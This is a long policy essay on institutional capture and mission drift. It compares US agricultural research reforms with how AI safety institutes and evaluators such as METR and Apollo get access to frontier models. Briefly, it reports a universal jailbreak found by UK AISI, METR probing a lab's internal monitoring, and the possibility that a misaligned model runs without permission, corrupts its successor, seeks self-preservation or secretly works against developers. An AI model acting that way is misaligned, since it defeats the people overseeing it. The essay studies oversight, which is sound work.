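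The only concrete requirement was that the secretary report to Congress every year on trends in family farming and on farms that families did not own. In 1985 Congress also required the secretary to identify coming developments in production and processing technology and evaluate how they might affect family farms. This was a good idea, because an honest assessment of the tomato harvester in 1960, say, would have shown that few growers could afford it, and engineers would still have had time to design a cheaper one.

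Nobody had to act on the assessment. In 1987 a federal court in Iowa ruled in *Kolb v. Naylor* that Congress had wanted only an assessment, and that private citizens could not sue under the clause. That left only Congress to enforce the clause. Congress let the reporting duty lapse in May 2000 under a general law that ended many recurring reports, though the policy statement is still law.

### Small programs beside the main one

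Congress also passed a separate law on small-farm research. It authorized the secretary to work with colleges on better management for small farms and on new enterprises suited to a small farm family's labor, skills and natural resources. The law took no money or staff from existing research. It also did not guarantee any new money, because an authorization only permits a program and Congress has to fund it through a separate appropriation.

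Research on sustainable farming was authorized but nearly went unfunded. USDA scientists had called in 1980 for a long-term, coordinated study of organic farming, and the 1985 farm bill approved research on farming with fewer purchased inputs such as chemicals. *Funds should be appropriated now for agricultural productivity research*, a plea from soon afterward, said that the sum involved was extremely small and the work at least six years overdue. Congress did provide the money, and USDA started the Low-Input Sustainable Agriculture program in 1988. In 1990 Congress expanded the program and required farmers to help plan, carry out and evaluate every project it funded.

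The program, now called Sustainable Agriculture Research and Education (SARE), did more than any other reform to change who makes decisions. Farmers are voting members of the regional councils that choose which projects get grants. In the late 1960s, by contrast, nearly all the outside advisers who helped plan the country's agricultural research had come from industry.

SARE is very small, however. It received about $37 million in fiscal 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Research* (2020) puts that year's discretionary budget for USDA's research, education and economics agencies at about $3.4 billion, so SARE's share was roughly 1 percent. That budget also covers farm statistics and extension, so SARE's share of research alone would be somewhat higher. A program this size can support good work that no company would pay for, such as trials of crop rotations, but it can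 do little to change how the rest of the budget is spent.

The Black land-grant colleges, known as the 1890 colleges after the year of the act that established them as a group, already concentrated on the people Hightower thought the system had neglected. The National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1996), a review by the research arm of the National Academies, credited them with a unique focus on small farmers, minority groups and low-income families. But they had much less money. States had to add at least a dollar of their own to each federal research dollar at the older colleges. They did not have to match federal funds at the 1890 colleges, which got only 2 percent of their agricultural research money from state budgets. The council recommended an equal matching requirement, and Congress began to phase one in under its 1998 reform act.

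### Bergland and labor-saving machines

Bergland is often remembered for declaring, around 1980, that federal money should not pay for research whose main effect was to replace willing farmworkers with machines. The department's measures were more cautious. In the foreword to *A Time to Choose*, Bergland described a group of public advisers and officials who were drafting guidelines for mechanization research, to make sure the department spent public funds in the public interest. This was apparently the Agricultural Mechanization Task Force. Deputy Secretary Jim Williams addressed its first meeting on July 1, 1980 (Williams 1980, *Remarks prepared for delivery by Deputy Secretary of Agriculture Jim Williams*). Carter lost the election four months later, and Bergland left office in January 1981, the month *A Time to Choose* came out.

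A new secretary can withdraw a predecessor's guidelines, so a strict rule might not have lasted long. It would also have been hard to apply. Jack Hanna's work on the tomato that made the harvester possible was plant breeding, and a list of banned mechanization projects could easily have missed it. Some labor-saving machines also help small farmers who work alone and cannot find or afford hired hands. Stations that got most of their money from their states could have moved a forbidden project to another budget.

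Bergland's study is more useful for explaining how the system worked. USDA conceded that research and extension programs had generally aimed at larger, innovative producers, expecting the benefits to trickle down to everyone else. It said this was hard to change because Washington gave the colleges money with almost no direction, so researchers responded to the immediate needs of local farming interests, and those already prominent had the most influence. As long as that continued, USDA expected the research to reinforce the existing pattern of farms. The study quoted Don Paarlberg, an agricultural economist, who wrote that the colleges had sped up the industrialization of farming "whatever its intent, whether real or professed or both". That is a fair description of mission drift, and it came from inside the establishment that Hightower had attacked.

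The study also argued on economic grounds for changing priorities. The long decline in farm labor had leveled off, while energy, chemicals and capital were becoming more expensive, so labor-saving research was no longer obviously the best investment. A station could have accepted that argument without taking a view on fairness to workers.

### The California lawsuit

Some critics went to court rather than wait for the federal government to act. In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a Davis group that supported small farmers and the rural poor, joined 19 farmworkers in suing the University of California, arguing that its research favored large farms, food processors and machinery makers. According to Vandermeer (1981), a biologist active in the farm-labor movement, the plaintiffs asked the court to stop the university from using public money for the research in dispute.

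The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reported that by the time a judge decided the case, the plaintiffs had dropped, or the courts had dismissed, every claim but one. One of the eliminated claims, that some of the university's regents improperly held interests in companies that benefited from its research, was close to an accusation of capture. Another was that helping private producers with public money amounted to an illegal gift. The remaining claim was that the university had ignored the purposes of the Hatch Act, which funds the experiment stations.

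In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh of Alameda County accepted that claim. He ordered the university to set up a process that would consider every group Congress had meant to benefit, with "primary consideration for the small family farmer". The university had 90 days to prepare a plan and had to report its progress annually for five years. The order did not name any project to stop or set a quota for small-farm research. But a lawyer for the plaintiffs predicted "a very substantial change" in the university's program, and the university's lawyer warned that research would become politicized.

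The federal money at stake was about 3 percent of the station's budget, but the order could have affected a much larger share of the research. The university spread its roughly $4 million a year in federal funds over 528 of its 1,327 research projects, or 40 percent of them, at about $7,600 per project. A duty attached to a small grant can affect every project the grant helps fund. But the university could have complied by moving its federal money to projects that plainly helped small farms and paying for the rest with state money. This would have changed how projects were funded more than what research was done.

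Nobody found out, because the California Court of Appeal overturned the order in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989). The three judges noted that the term "small family farmer" appears neither in the Hatch Act nor in its legislative history. The aims that do appear include efficient production and marketing, a prosperous rural life and the welfare of consumers, and almost any agricultural research serves at least one. The act does not specify how a station should choose between them.

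The judges dealt with that silence by applying the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. It required courts to accept any reasonable interpretation of a silent or ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. USDA administered the Hatch Act. In its manual, USDA asked stations to review the need for a project and its scientific merit, but did not ask them to work out which groups would gain or lose. USDA had approved the university's procedures and found every Hatch-funded project consistent with the act.

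The plaintiffs also relied on the 1977 family-farm clause. The California Court of Appeal replied that Congress had attached only a reporting duty to the clause, and cited the Iowa ruling. The court also treated the separate law on small-farm research as a reason to leave the main program alone, because by passing a special law to help small farmers, Congress had chosen not to narrow the Hatch Act for that purpose.

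The trial court had never found that Hatch money paid for research that injured small farmers or anyone else. The appeal did not depend on that point, because the judges had to decide only whether Congress required a review process. Neither Marsh's order nor its reversal therefore settles whether the university's research did harm.

The university objected mainly on grounds of academic freedom. It argued that it should choose projects solely on scientific merit, and that a duty to design research for small farmers or other interest groups would paralyze that freedom. The plaintiffs answered that the university was ignoring the purposes of the act, and that research that helped small farmers would inevitably help agriculture as a whole. The judges declined to choose between these positions because they thought a court was not the place to debate national farm policy.

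The university was right to worry about a judge supervising its research plans for five years. But scientific merit is no basis for choosing between a study of large harvesters and an equally well-designed study of cheap ones. That choice depends on somebody's priorities, and the engineers had already asked large growers for theirs. Funders can also judge merit and public benefit separately. At the National Institutes of Health, scientists first review the quality of a proposal, and a council that includes nonscientists can then adjust the decision to reflect public priorities. The National Research Council recommended a similar system for competitive farm research grants, although it noted that the health councils mostly affect decisions at the margin.

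In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's experience. A court that heard the California case today could not accept USDA's reading merely because it was reasonable. The plaintiffs would probably still lose, because the words they needed are not in the Hatch Act and the appeal judges also relied on *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 decision in which the Supreme Court told courts not to invent procedures for agencies. *Loper Bright* also did not reopen earlier cases decided under *Chevron*. A lawsuit like this needs a statute that names the people an institution must serve, and most AI safety institutes have no statute.

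### A duty to consult

Since 1977, Congress had been trying to widen the range of advice that reached agricultural researchers. The farm act of that year authorized a national Users Advisory Board, on which consumers, environmentalists, nutritionists and laborers sat with farmers, suppliers and food processors. The board recommended priorities, including work on diet and chronic disease, but had no control over the colleges' budgets. The experiment stations' own committee also published priorities, which the National Research Council found so broad that almost any project would fit.

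In 1996 the council recommended that a college receive USDA research and extension funds only if it could show that a wide variety of people had effective input into its priorities. At least every two years, the college would also have to specify which areas would get more emphasis and which would get less. Specifying what would get less is more demanding, because any institution can add rural poverty to a list of priorities, but naming what it will cut to make room shows that it means to do the work.

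Two years later Congress enacted a weaker version in the Agricultural Research, Extension, and Education Reform Act of 1998. Colleges have to "solicit and consider" recommendations from the people who conduct or use their research and extension. The duty covers only formula funds, the federal money that Congress distributes by a fixed formula, and leaves out competitive grants, state money and industry money. USDA's *Stakeholder Input Requirements for Recipients of Agricultural Research, Education, and Extension* (2000) sets out the details. Every year a college must report how it encouraged people to take part, identified them, collected their views and considered what they said, but it does not have to cut anything.

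USDA can withhold formula funds from a college that fails to comply and give them to other colleges. On paper this was the toughest penalty in any of the reforms, but the standard is low. The process must be "open, fair, and accessible" and treat everyone with dignity and respect. A college could satisfy the rule by holding a public meeting and listening politely, then carry on with its existing plans.

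Members of the public pointed this out at the time. USDA received 89 comments on its draft, 84 of them from individuals and interest groups. Sixty of those complained that the draft gave no adequate guidance on what counted as a reasonable process, and 62 wanted minimum standards of public accountability. These would have required a college to explain why it rejected a recommendation and to make a good-faith effort to involve groups it had neglected. Eighteen commenters accused USDA of supporting "business as usual" or the "status quo". USDA had developed the draft in consultation with the colleges, and two commenters suspected that the colleges had pressured it.

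In response, USDA added the definition of a fair process, which it said it had left out by mistake, and required colleges to report how they had considered the input. But it rejected most of the proposed standards, for understandable reasons. The same rule had to cover large state universities and small tribal colleges that had only just begun receiving these funds, and one dean or director complained that paperwork was already taking resources away from programs. USDA estimated that the report would take each institution about 57 hours, including fewer than 24 to decide whether its priorities needed to change.

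Nine commenters said that the colleges tended to serve agribusiness over the public good. USDA disagreed, saying the colleges focused on the needs of the public at large, but nineteen years earlier it had written that the colleges' research and extension programs generally aimed at larger producers. USDA also said that some colleges' new five-year plans reached beyond their traditional audiences, but these plans are weak evidence because the colleges wrote them to qualify for the money. The department promised to evaluate the rule after two years. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and Purpose* (2000) in December 2025.

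### Where the research effort went

If the earlier reforms had changed the main research portfolio, some sign of the change should have been visible by the mid-1990s. The National Research Council's review gives research shares for 1992 and 1994, which can be compared with Hightower's count for 1969.

| Year | Type of research | Share | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | "People-oriented" research, as Hightower counted it | under 5% | Scientist-years |
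| 1992 | Food and nutrition for optimal health | a little over 3% | Scientist-years |
| 1992 | Social science issues | about 12% | Scientist-years |
| 1994 | Food science and human nutrition | 4.7% | Spending |
| 1994 | People, communities and institutions | 3.8% | Spending |

These rows cannot be read as a time series because the categories differ and some figures measure people while others measure money. The 1992 figure of 12 percent for social science does not establish an improvement on 1969, because the category is broad and does not show how much of the work concerned poor or small-scale farmers. The closest match to Hightower's category is probably research on people, communities and institutions, which received 3.8 percent of spending in 1994. The National Research Council concluded that agricultural research still focused mainly on crops, animals and forests, and that food safety,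 the environment, rural poverty and opportunities for small farms appeared to get only minor shares.

Even a real shift might be hard to see in this data. USDA has recorded publicly funded projects in one inventory since 1966, but the council found the inventory's categories too general to show changes in emphasis, and researchers did not have to report who would benefit. The record for formula funds was worse, because no generally accessible document explained how the stations had used them or why. More than two decades after Hightower complained about secrecy, outsiders still could not trace federal money to the people it helped.

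Research did change where Congress set money aside for particular topics. *Institutional Change Within the Land-Grant System* found that Congress increasingly reserved special grants to the experiment stations for topics such as water quality, nutrition and ways to control pests with fewer chemicals. These grants rose from $12.9 million in 1982 to $39.6 million in 1990. The study connects the new priorities to pressure from environmental, consumer and animal welfare groups, including the California lawsuit, so the suit may have had some influence even though the plaintiffs lost. But in 1989 the special grants came to $29.1 million, a little over 1 percent of the public budget for agricultural research, which exceeded $2.2 billion. SARE's share of the budget of USDA's research agencies was about the same in 2020.

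Competitive grants grew faster, but mainly in response to a different complaint, that the quality of agricultural research was poor. Partly for that reason, USDA started them in 1977 and opened them to scientists outside the land-grant system. The program grew from $15 million in 1978 to $97 million in 1992. It favored basic research, and nonscientists had no direct part in choosing the projects, so it probably gave more weight to scientists' professional interests and did little for small farmers. USDA still awarded less than 7 percent of its research money competitively in 1994.

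The council's figures predate the 1998 duty to consult, so they cannot show whether it worked. Later evidence is thinner and mostly points to continuity. In surveys by Barham and colleagues, scientists' reasons for choosing research problems changed little between 1989 and 2015. If the consultations had redirected research on a large scale, scientists would presumably have started giving more weight to what outsiders asked for. A college's managers may have changed priorities without the scientists noticing, for instance by hiring in different fields, but the effect would be slow and partial.

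The reforms also lost the people who might have insisted on enforcement. Criticism like Hightower's had faded by about 1990, partly because it never won much support from the family farmers the critics claimed to represent. Activists split into two movements, one for sustainable and local food and one against genetically modified crops and the globalization of farming. Both focused increasingly on companies and consumers and less on how colleges chose their research. That left few organized groups with a reason to read a college's annual report on consultation or to protest when the family-farm report lapsed.

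SARE had a more dependable constituency. Organic growers and environmental groups wanted the research and could use it, and Congress gave them a program with its own budget and let farmers vote on the grants. Farmworkers had the strongest complaint about mechanization, but none of the reforms gave them a program of their own or a vote on grants.

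## Access agreements and the bargaining behind them

An access agreement, which is usually voluntary, lets an institute test a lab's models. A lab can prevent a pre-deployment test by withholding the model, whereas agricultural scientists could usually start a project without a company's consent. Governments have announced these agreements in press releases that leave out most of the terms. Accounts of particular tests provide some of the missing details and suggest that the lab makes most of the important choices.

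### One test, from request to report

In April 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. Public accounts give the results but few of the terms, so some of the steps described here come from other tests.

The developer decides when a safety institute gets a model and which version it gets. An institute can ask for a model, but only the developer knows when one will be ready and when it will launch. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep adjusting the model and its filters until launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints give testers more time but may differ from the product. The final version is the right one for judging the product, but by the time it is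 ready, the developer has usually set a launch date and has a strong reason to keep it.

Testing the final version also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, points out that a company uses a model internally long before selling it. During that time, a misaligned model could run without permission on the company's systems or try to corrupt its successor.

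Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. They want the safeguards off when measuring what the model can do, because it may refuse a task it is able to perform. Testing the safeguards themselves requires having them on, set up as customers will encounter them. American developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI apparently got less access from Google DeepMind for an early Gemini model. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, criticized the company for sharing the model only with its safety filters in place and for not letting testers fine-tune it, which means training it further to bring out hidden abilities. Under those terms, testers could measure what an ordinary user would get, but not what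 someone who had removed the filters could do.

UK AISI tested both the abilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5. It found the model to be the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Its red team got past the safeguards in six hours with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request.

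The length of UK AISI's testing period is not public, but other testers have complained of being rushed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025. METR warned that the models would probably have scored higher if it had spent longer drawing out their abilities. Short tests tend to err in the lab's favor because a rushed tester is much more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there.

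Testers can also do more if they know how the lab trained and used the model, but UK AISI's researchers reportedly do not get this information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They shared their most capable internal models, the unedited reasoning those models write before they answer, and non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

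Institutes also need to keep their test questions secret, because a lab that sees them could train its next model to handle those questions and little else. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot set up so that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google DeepMind's researchers expected the arrangement to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

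A company may get to read a report before it comes out. In September 2025, for example, UK AISI received an early snapshot of a model to test for threats such as self-preservation. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside evaluators of that model could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company also published its own summary of their main findings, which is all that many readers will see. A review can catch errors and keep dangerous details out of print, but it also gives the company time to prepare its reply.

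UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and published the finding. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI was unable to run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", so it could not tell the public whether the released model still had the flaw. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The model may well have been safe, since OpenAI also monitors use and bans suspicious accounts. Even so, a right to retest the launch version would have been more useful here than several extra days of testing at the start.

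### What is public about the agreements

The US center signed its first access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set up a framework for the center to receive major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing their risks. The center also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

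In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and gave more detail about how testing works. The labs supply models with weakened safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST also disclosed that it had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The government thus attributed the changes to its own new priorities, not to demands from the labs. Outsiders cannot check what else changed, because they have neither the original nor the renegotiated text.

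The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted, or any controls it might impose after a bad result. Neither announcement answers these questions:

- How many days before launch must a lab supply the model, and can the center retest it after a fix?
- Does the lab have to explain how it trained the model?
- Can the lab review, redact or block a public report?
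- Can the lab end the agreement at will, and would anybody outside hear about it?

The last two matter most for mission drift, because they determine what the center could lose by reporting an honest but unwelcome finding. Some of the missing terms may come from voluntary standards. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers for early access to frontier models without requiring it. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials then began negotiating standards with the companies on benchmarks, timelines and who gets access to new models at home and abroad.

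American agencies often use another legal form for joint work with companies, the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which Congress created in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company. The company can also contribute money, and it gets an option to license inventions from the work. The laboratory can keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests. This would be a significant power for a testing body, because the public needs the results.

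There is no public evidence that CRADAs govern the testing of frontier models. NIST required them from members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a separate research group with more than 200 members. But it called the 2024 testing agreements memoranda of understanding, and it has not named the legal form of the 2026 ones. The legal form matters more for what the center discovers itself than for what the labs hand over, because federal law already forbids officials to reveal a company's trade secrets.

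Britain also uses memoranda. Its technology department signed them with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. They are voluntary statements of intent that cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services. Google DeepMind said its cooperation with UK AISI would include sharing models, data and ideas for joint research. The memoranda do not specify how long UK AISI gets with each model or who reads its drafts. They also complicate UK AISI's position, because its parent department is seeking the labs' help with economic policy.

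### A simple model of the bargain

The following model is an illustration. A lab gets a benefit B from a test, such as expert attacks on its product and the credibility that comes with a government tester. A damaging public finding would do the lab harm C, and the test has probability p of leading to one. The lab's average gain from the test is B − pC, so it grants access only while p is below B/C.

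Suppose a lab gains $10 million from giving an institute access and loses $50 million if the institute publishes a damaging finding. Suppose also that an institute that tests thoroughly and publishes freely has a 30 percent chance of producing such a finding. The lab's expected cost is $15 million, which exceeds the benefit, so it refuses access. To regain access, the institute has to bring the chance of publishing a damaging finding below 20 percent. If it tests as hard as before, it has to withhold more than a third of its damaging findings from the public.

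An institute could publish fewer damaging reports about a lab without writing anything false or being threatened, by choosing easier questions, wording its conclusions blandly or publishing months after launch. But damaging reports also become rarer when the institute warns the lab early and the lab repairs the flaw, which leaves the public better off. A low rate of damaging reports is therefore not evidence of drift unless the reason for it is known.

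Suppose the lab loses R if it refuses a test. It then grants access as long as B + R is greater than pC, so the highest p it accepts rises to (B + R)/C.

| Cost of refusing (R) | Highest p the lab accepts | Result for an institute with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | Loses access |
| $5 million | 0.3 | Borderline |
| $10 million | 0.4 | Keeps access |
| $40 million | 1.0 | Keeps access, almost whatever it publishes |

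Mandatory access works like the last row if refusal means the lab cannot release its model, but not if the law imposes only a small penalty. If the fine were $2 million, the lab would accept a p of only 0.24 and would still shut out the honest institute, even though doing so would break the law.

Refusing a test can hurt a lab even if no law penalizes it. Customers might ask why the lab's rivals submit to tests and it does not. The American government also has other ways to hurt a lab. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that in spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its Mythos preview to 70 more organizations. A company in that position might hesitate to refuse even a formally voluntary test.

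The model can also explain why a lab would ask the government to make testing mandatory. If one lab volunteers for strict tests and its rival refuses, only the volunteer risks C. A law requiring the tests would impose the same risk on both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. His stated reason is the danger from models like Mythos, but the proposal would also remove a competitive disadvantage for a company that already submits to a lot of testing.

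The model ignores that B partly depends on p. Automatic approval is worth little to a lab, so labs should want a tester that is willing to criticize them, though even one that wasn't would still find bugs for free. The model also ignores that a lab can give partial access. If halving the testing time halves p to 0.15, the lab's expected cost drops to $7.5 million and it can agree to testing. The public then learns less, even though the institute has not softened anything.

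### How the model fits the record

Limited access is easier to document than outright refusal. The filtered Gemini, the hurried test of o3 and the unverified fix to GPT-5.5 all fit the version of the model in which labs give less access. Access could also lapse for long periods. METR evaluated early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, but Stein-Perlman wrote in May 2024 that it seemed to have had no special access since. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation between March 2023 and August 2024.

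None of this establishes that labs were protecting themselves from bad findings. Companies rush launches for commercial reasons, which presumably hurts their own safety teams too, and in 2023 and 2024 few labs had a secure way to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. The bargaining account would have stronger support if harsh testers lost access more often than gentle ones.

Over the past two years, labs have mostly continued to work with evaluators that criticized them. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR (2026) wrote. Five months later Anthropic announced that it was giving METR wider access. OpenAI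 continued to work with METR after the complaint about o3, and in November 2026 it agreed to further assessments, a few weeks after METR had published gaps in its monitoring. Labs have also continued to give UK AISI their models, even though it keeps finding major gaps in them.

In the terms of the model, either refusal already does the labs some harm or C is lower than one might expect. The GPT-5.5 case suggests that C can be quite low, since OpenAI launched anyway and could describe the jailbreak as a problem that testing had helped it solve. Such findings are embarrassing for a few days. A finding that a lab could not fix before launch, such as a dangerous ability that no available safeguard contains, would do far more damage and would be the real test of the arrangement.

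Caution is also needed because the public record may leave out companies that withdrew. During the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. All four named participants stayed, but readers would not have known if a fifth had left. A government institute whose agreements allow the same thing could lose access to a lab without anyone outside noticing.

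The best evidence of this pressure is METR's account of the same pilot. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the process. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible. Cutting weak, irrelevant claims is good editing, but it favors the companies if weak flattering claims don't get the same scrutiny.

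METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. Its account therefore suggests that dependence on access can influence an evaluator even without payment. Its list of evaluations also suggests such dependence. Of the 15 entries, 12 involved the developer, and the other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which had published the weights.

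UK AISI and the US center may handle these pressures better than METR, since a government is harder for companies to ignore and their staff's salaries do not depend on the number of models they test. But their officials also have ministers to worry about, which may make them handle the pressures worse. If either body explained frankly what it had left out and why, that would be better evidence about drift than the number of models it has tested.

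### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12. Both companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

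The promise responds to weaknesses in ordinary pre-deployment testing. Evaluators working inside a company do not have to wait for a launch candidate. They can follow a model through training and ask engineers what a strange result means. By mid-October six METR employees had company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) committed the company to letting METR publish its risk assessments. It also listed independence among the qualities evaluators need, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

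Anthropic had no veto over the evaluators' conclusions, but it did have one over their evidence, as the first major report showed. News coverage emphasized the lack of a veto, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. The report, by METR, examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

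Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a report on how a lab speeds up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed the redactions and included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see the conclusion but cannot check the argument for it, so they have to trust METR's judgment. METR's independence therefore matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

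*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay by Gyges (2026), had argued in September that METR lacks that independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are a fair reply to that argument. Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, because the law put them there, so Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors fails on the point that matters most for bargaining.

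OpenAI's version is narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has a defined topic and receives the internal material that OpenAI considers necessary for it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than oversight. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.

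Apollo has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The restriction on what employees say could be a serious limit, since outsiders often learn where to look by talking to a worried engineer.

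| Arrangement | Company's power over the report | What the evaluator may reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four labs, early 2026 | Could redact its own non-public information, or leave silently; no right to approve the public report | Redactions it judged highly relevant |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
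| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | May request redactions of confidential information | How redactions affect the conclusions; OpenAI's refusals to confirm |
| UK AISI and the US center | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The dispute over embedded evaluators is mostly about evidence and scope. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper on licensed private bodies that would check AI systems, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. They also object that embedding evaluators makes it normal for the developer to set the terms. That fairly describes both schemes, although the published redaction rules improve on earlier contracts, some of which required METR to submit reports for the company's approval.

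UK AISI and the US center could cite the private evaluators as a precedent and ask for the same right to announce redactions. A lab would struggle to explain why it gave that right to a nonprofit and refused it to a government. But private evaluators also compete with the institutes, because a lab that can get credibility from METR needs an institute's approval less. If that lowered B in the example from $10 million to $7 million, the highest p the lab would accept would fall from 0.2 to 0.14. Classified testing is the main service private evaluators can't easily replace, because only governments can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The public is also less likely to see the results of this testing than those of the institutes' other work.

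## Money and staff

An institute with access to a model still needs money and skilled people to test it. Labs have far more money and experienced staff than governments do. There is no public evidence that any lab pays an AI safety institute for its verdicts, but companies supply some of the computing power and research funding that institutes use. Many of the people institutes most want to hire have also worked for a lab or could soon do so.

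### What a small budget buys

Congress allocated $10 million to the US center for fiscal 2026, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations noted in a letter asking for more. That amount was a maximum. The instructions quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million could go to the center.

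UK AISI has roughly eight times as much money as the US center, but the labs spend far more than either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. That figure, which excludes salaries, is 500 times the US center's annual allocation and about 60 times UK AISI's.

A tester does not need to match this, because examining a finished model costs much less than building one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that computing for a serious evaluation program would cost millions of dollars a year. That would still be a large part of the US center's budget.

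Cheap tests can also understate a model's cyber risk. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that anyone reading an estimate of this risk should check how much computing power the testers used, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a certain attack on each independent attempt. A tester who pays for 10 attempts has an 18 percent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. With 100 attempts, which a criminal group or a foreign government might well pay for, the chance is 87 percent.

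The company being tested often controls the price of test attempts. A public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI in Bristol can't run a closed model, so an institute must either buy access to the model or accept it for free. The announcements of the access agreements don't specify which.

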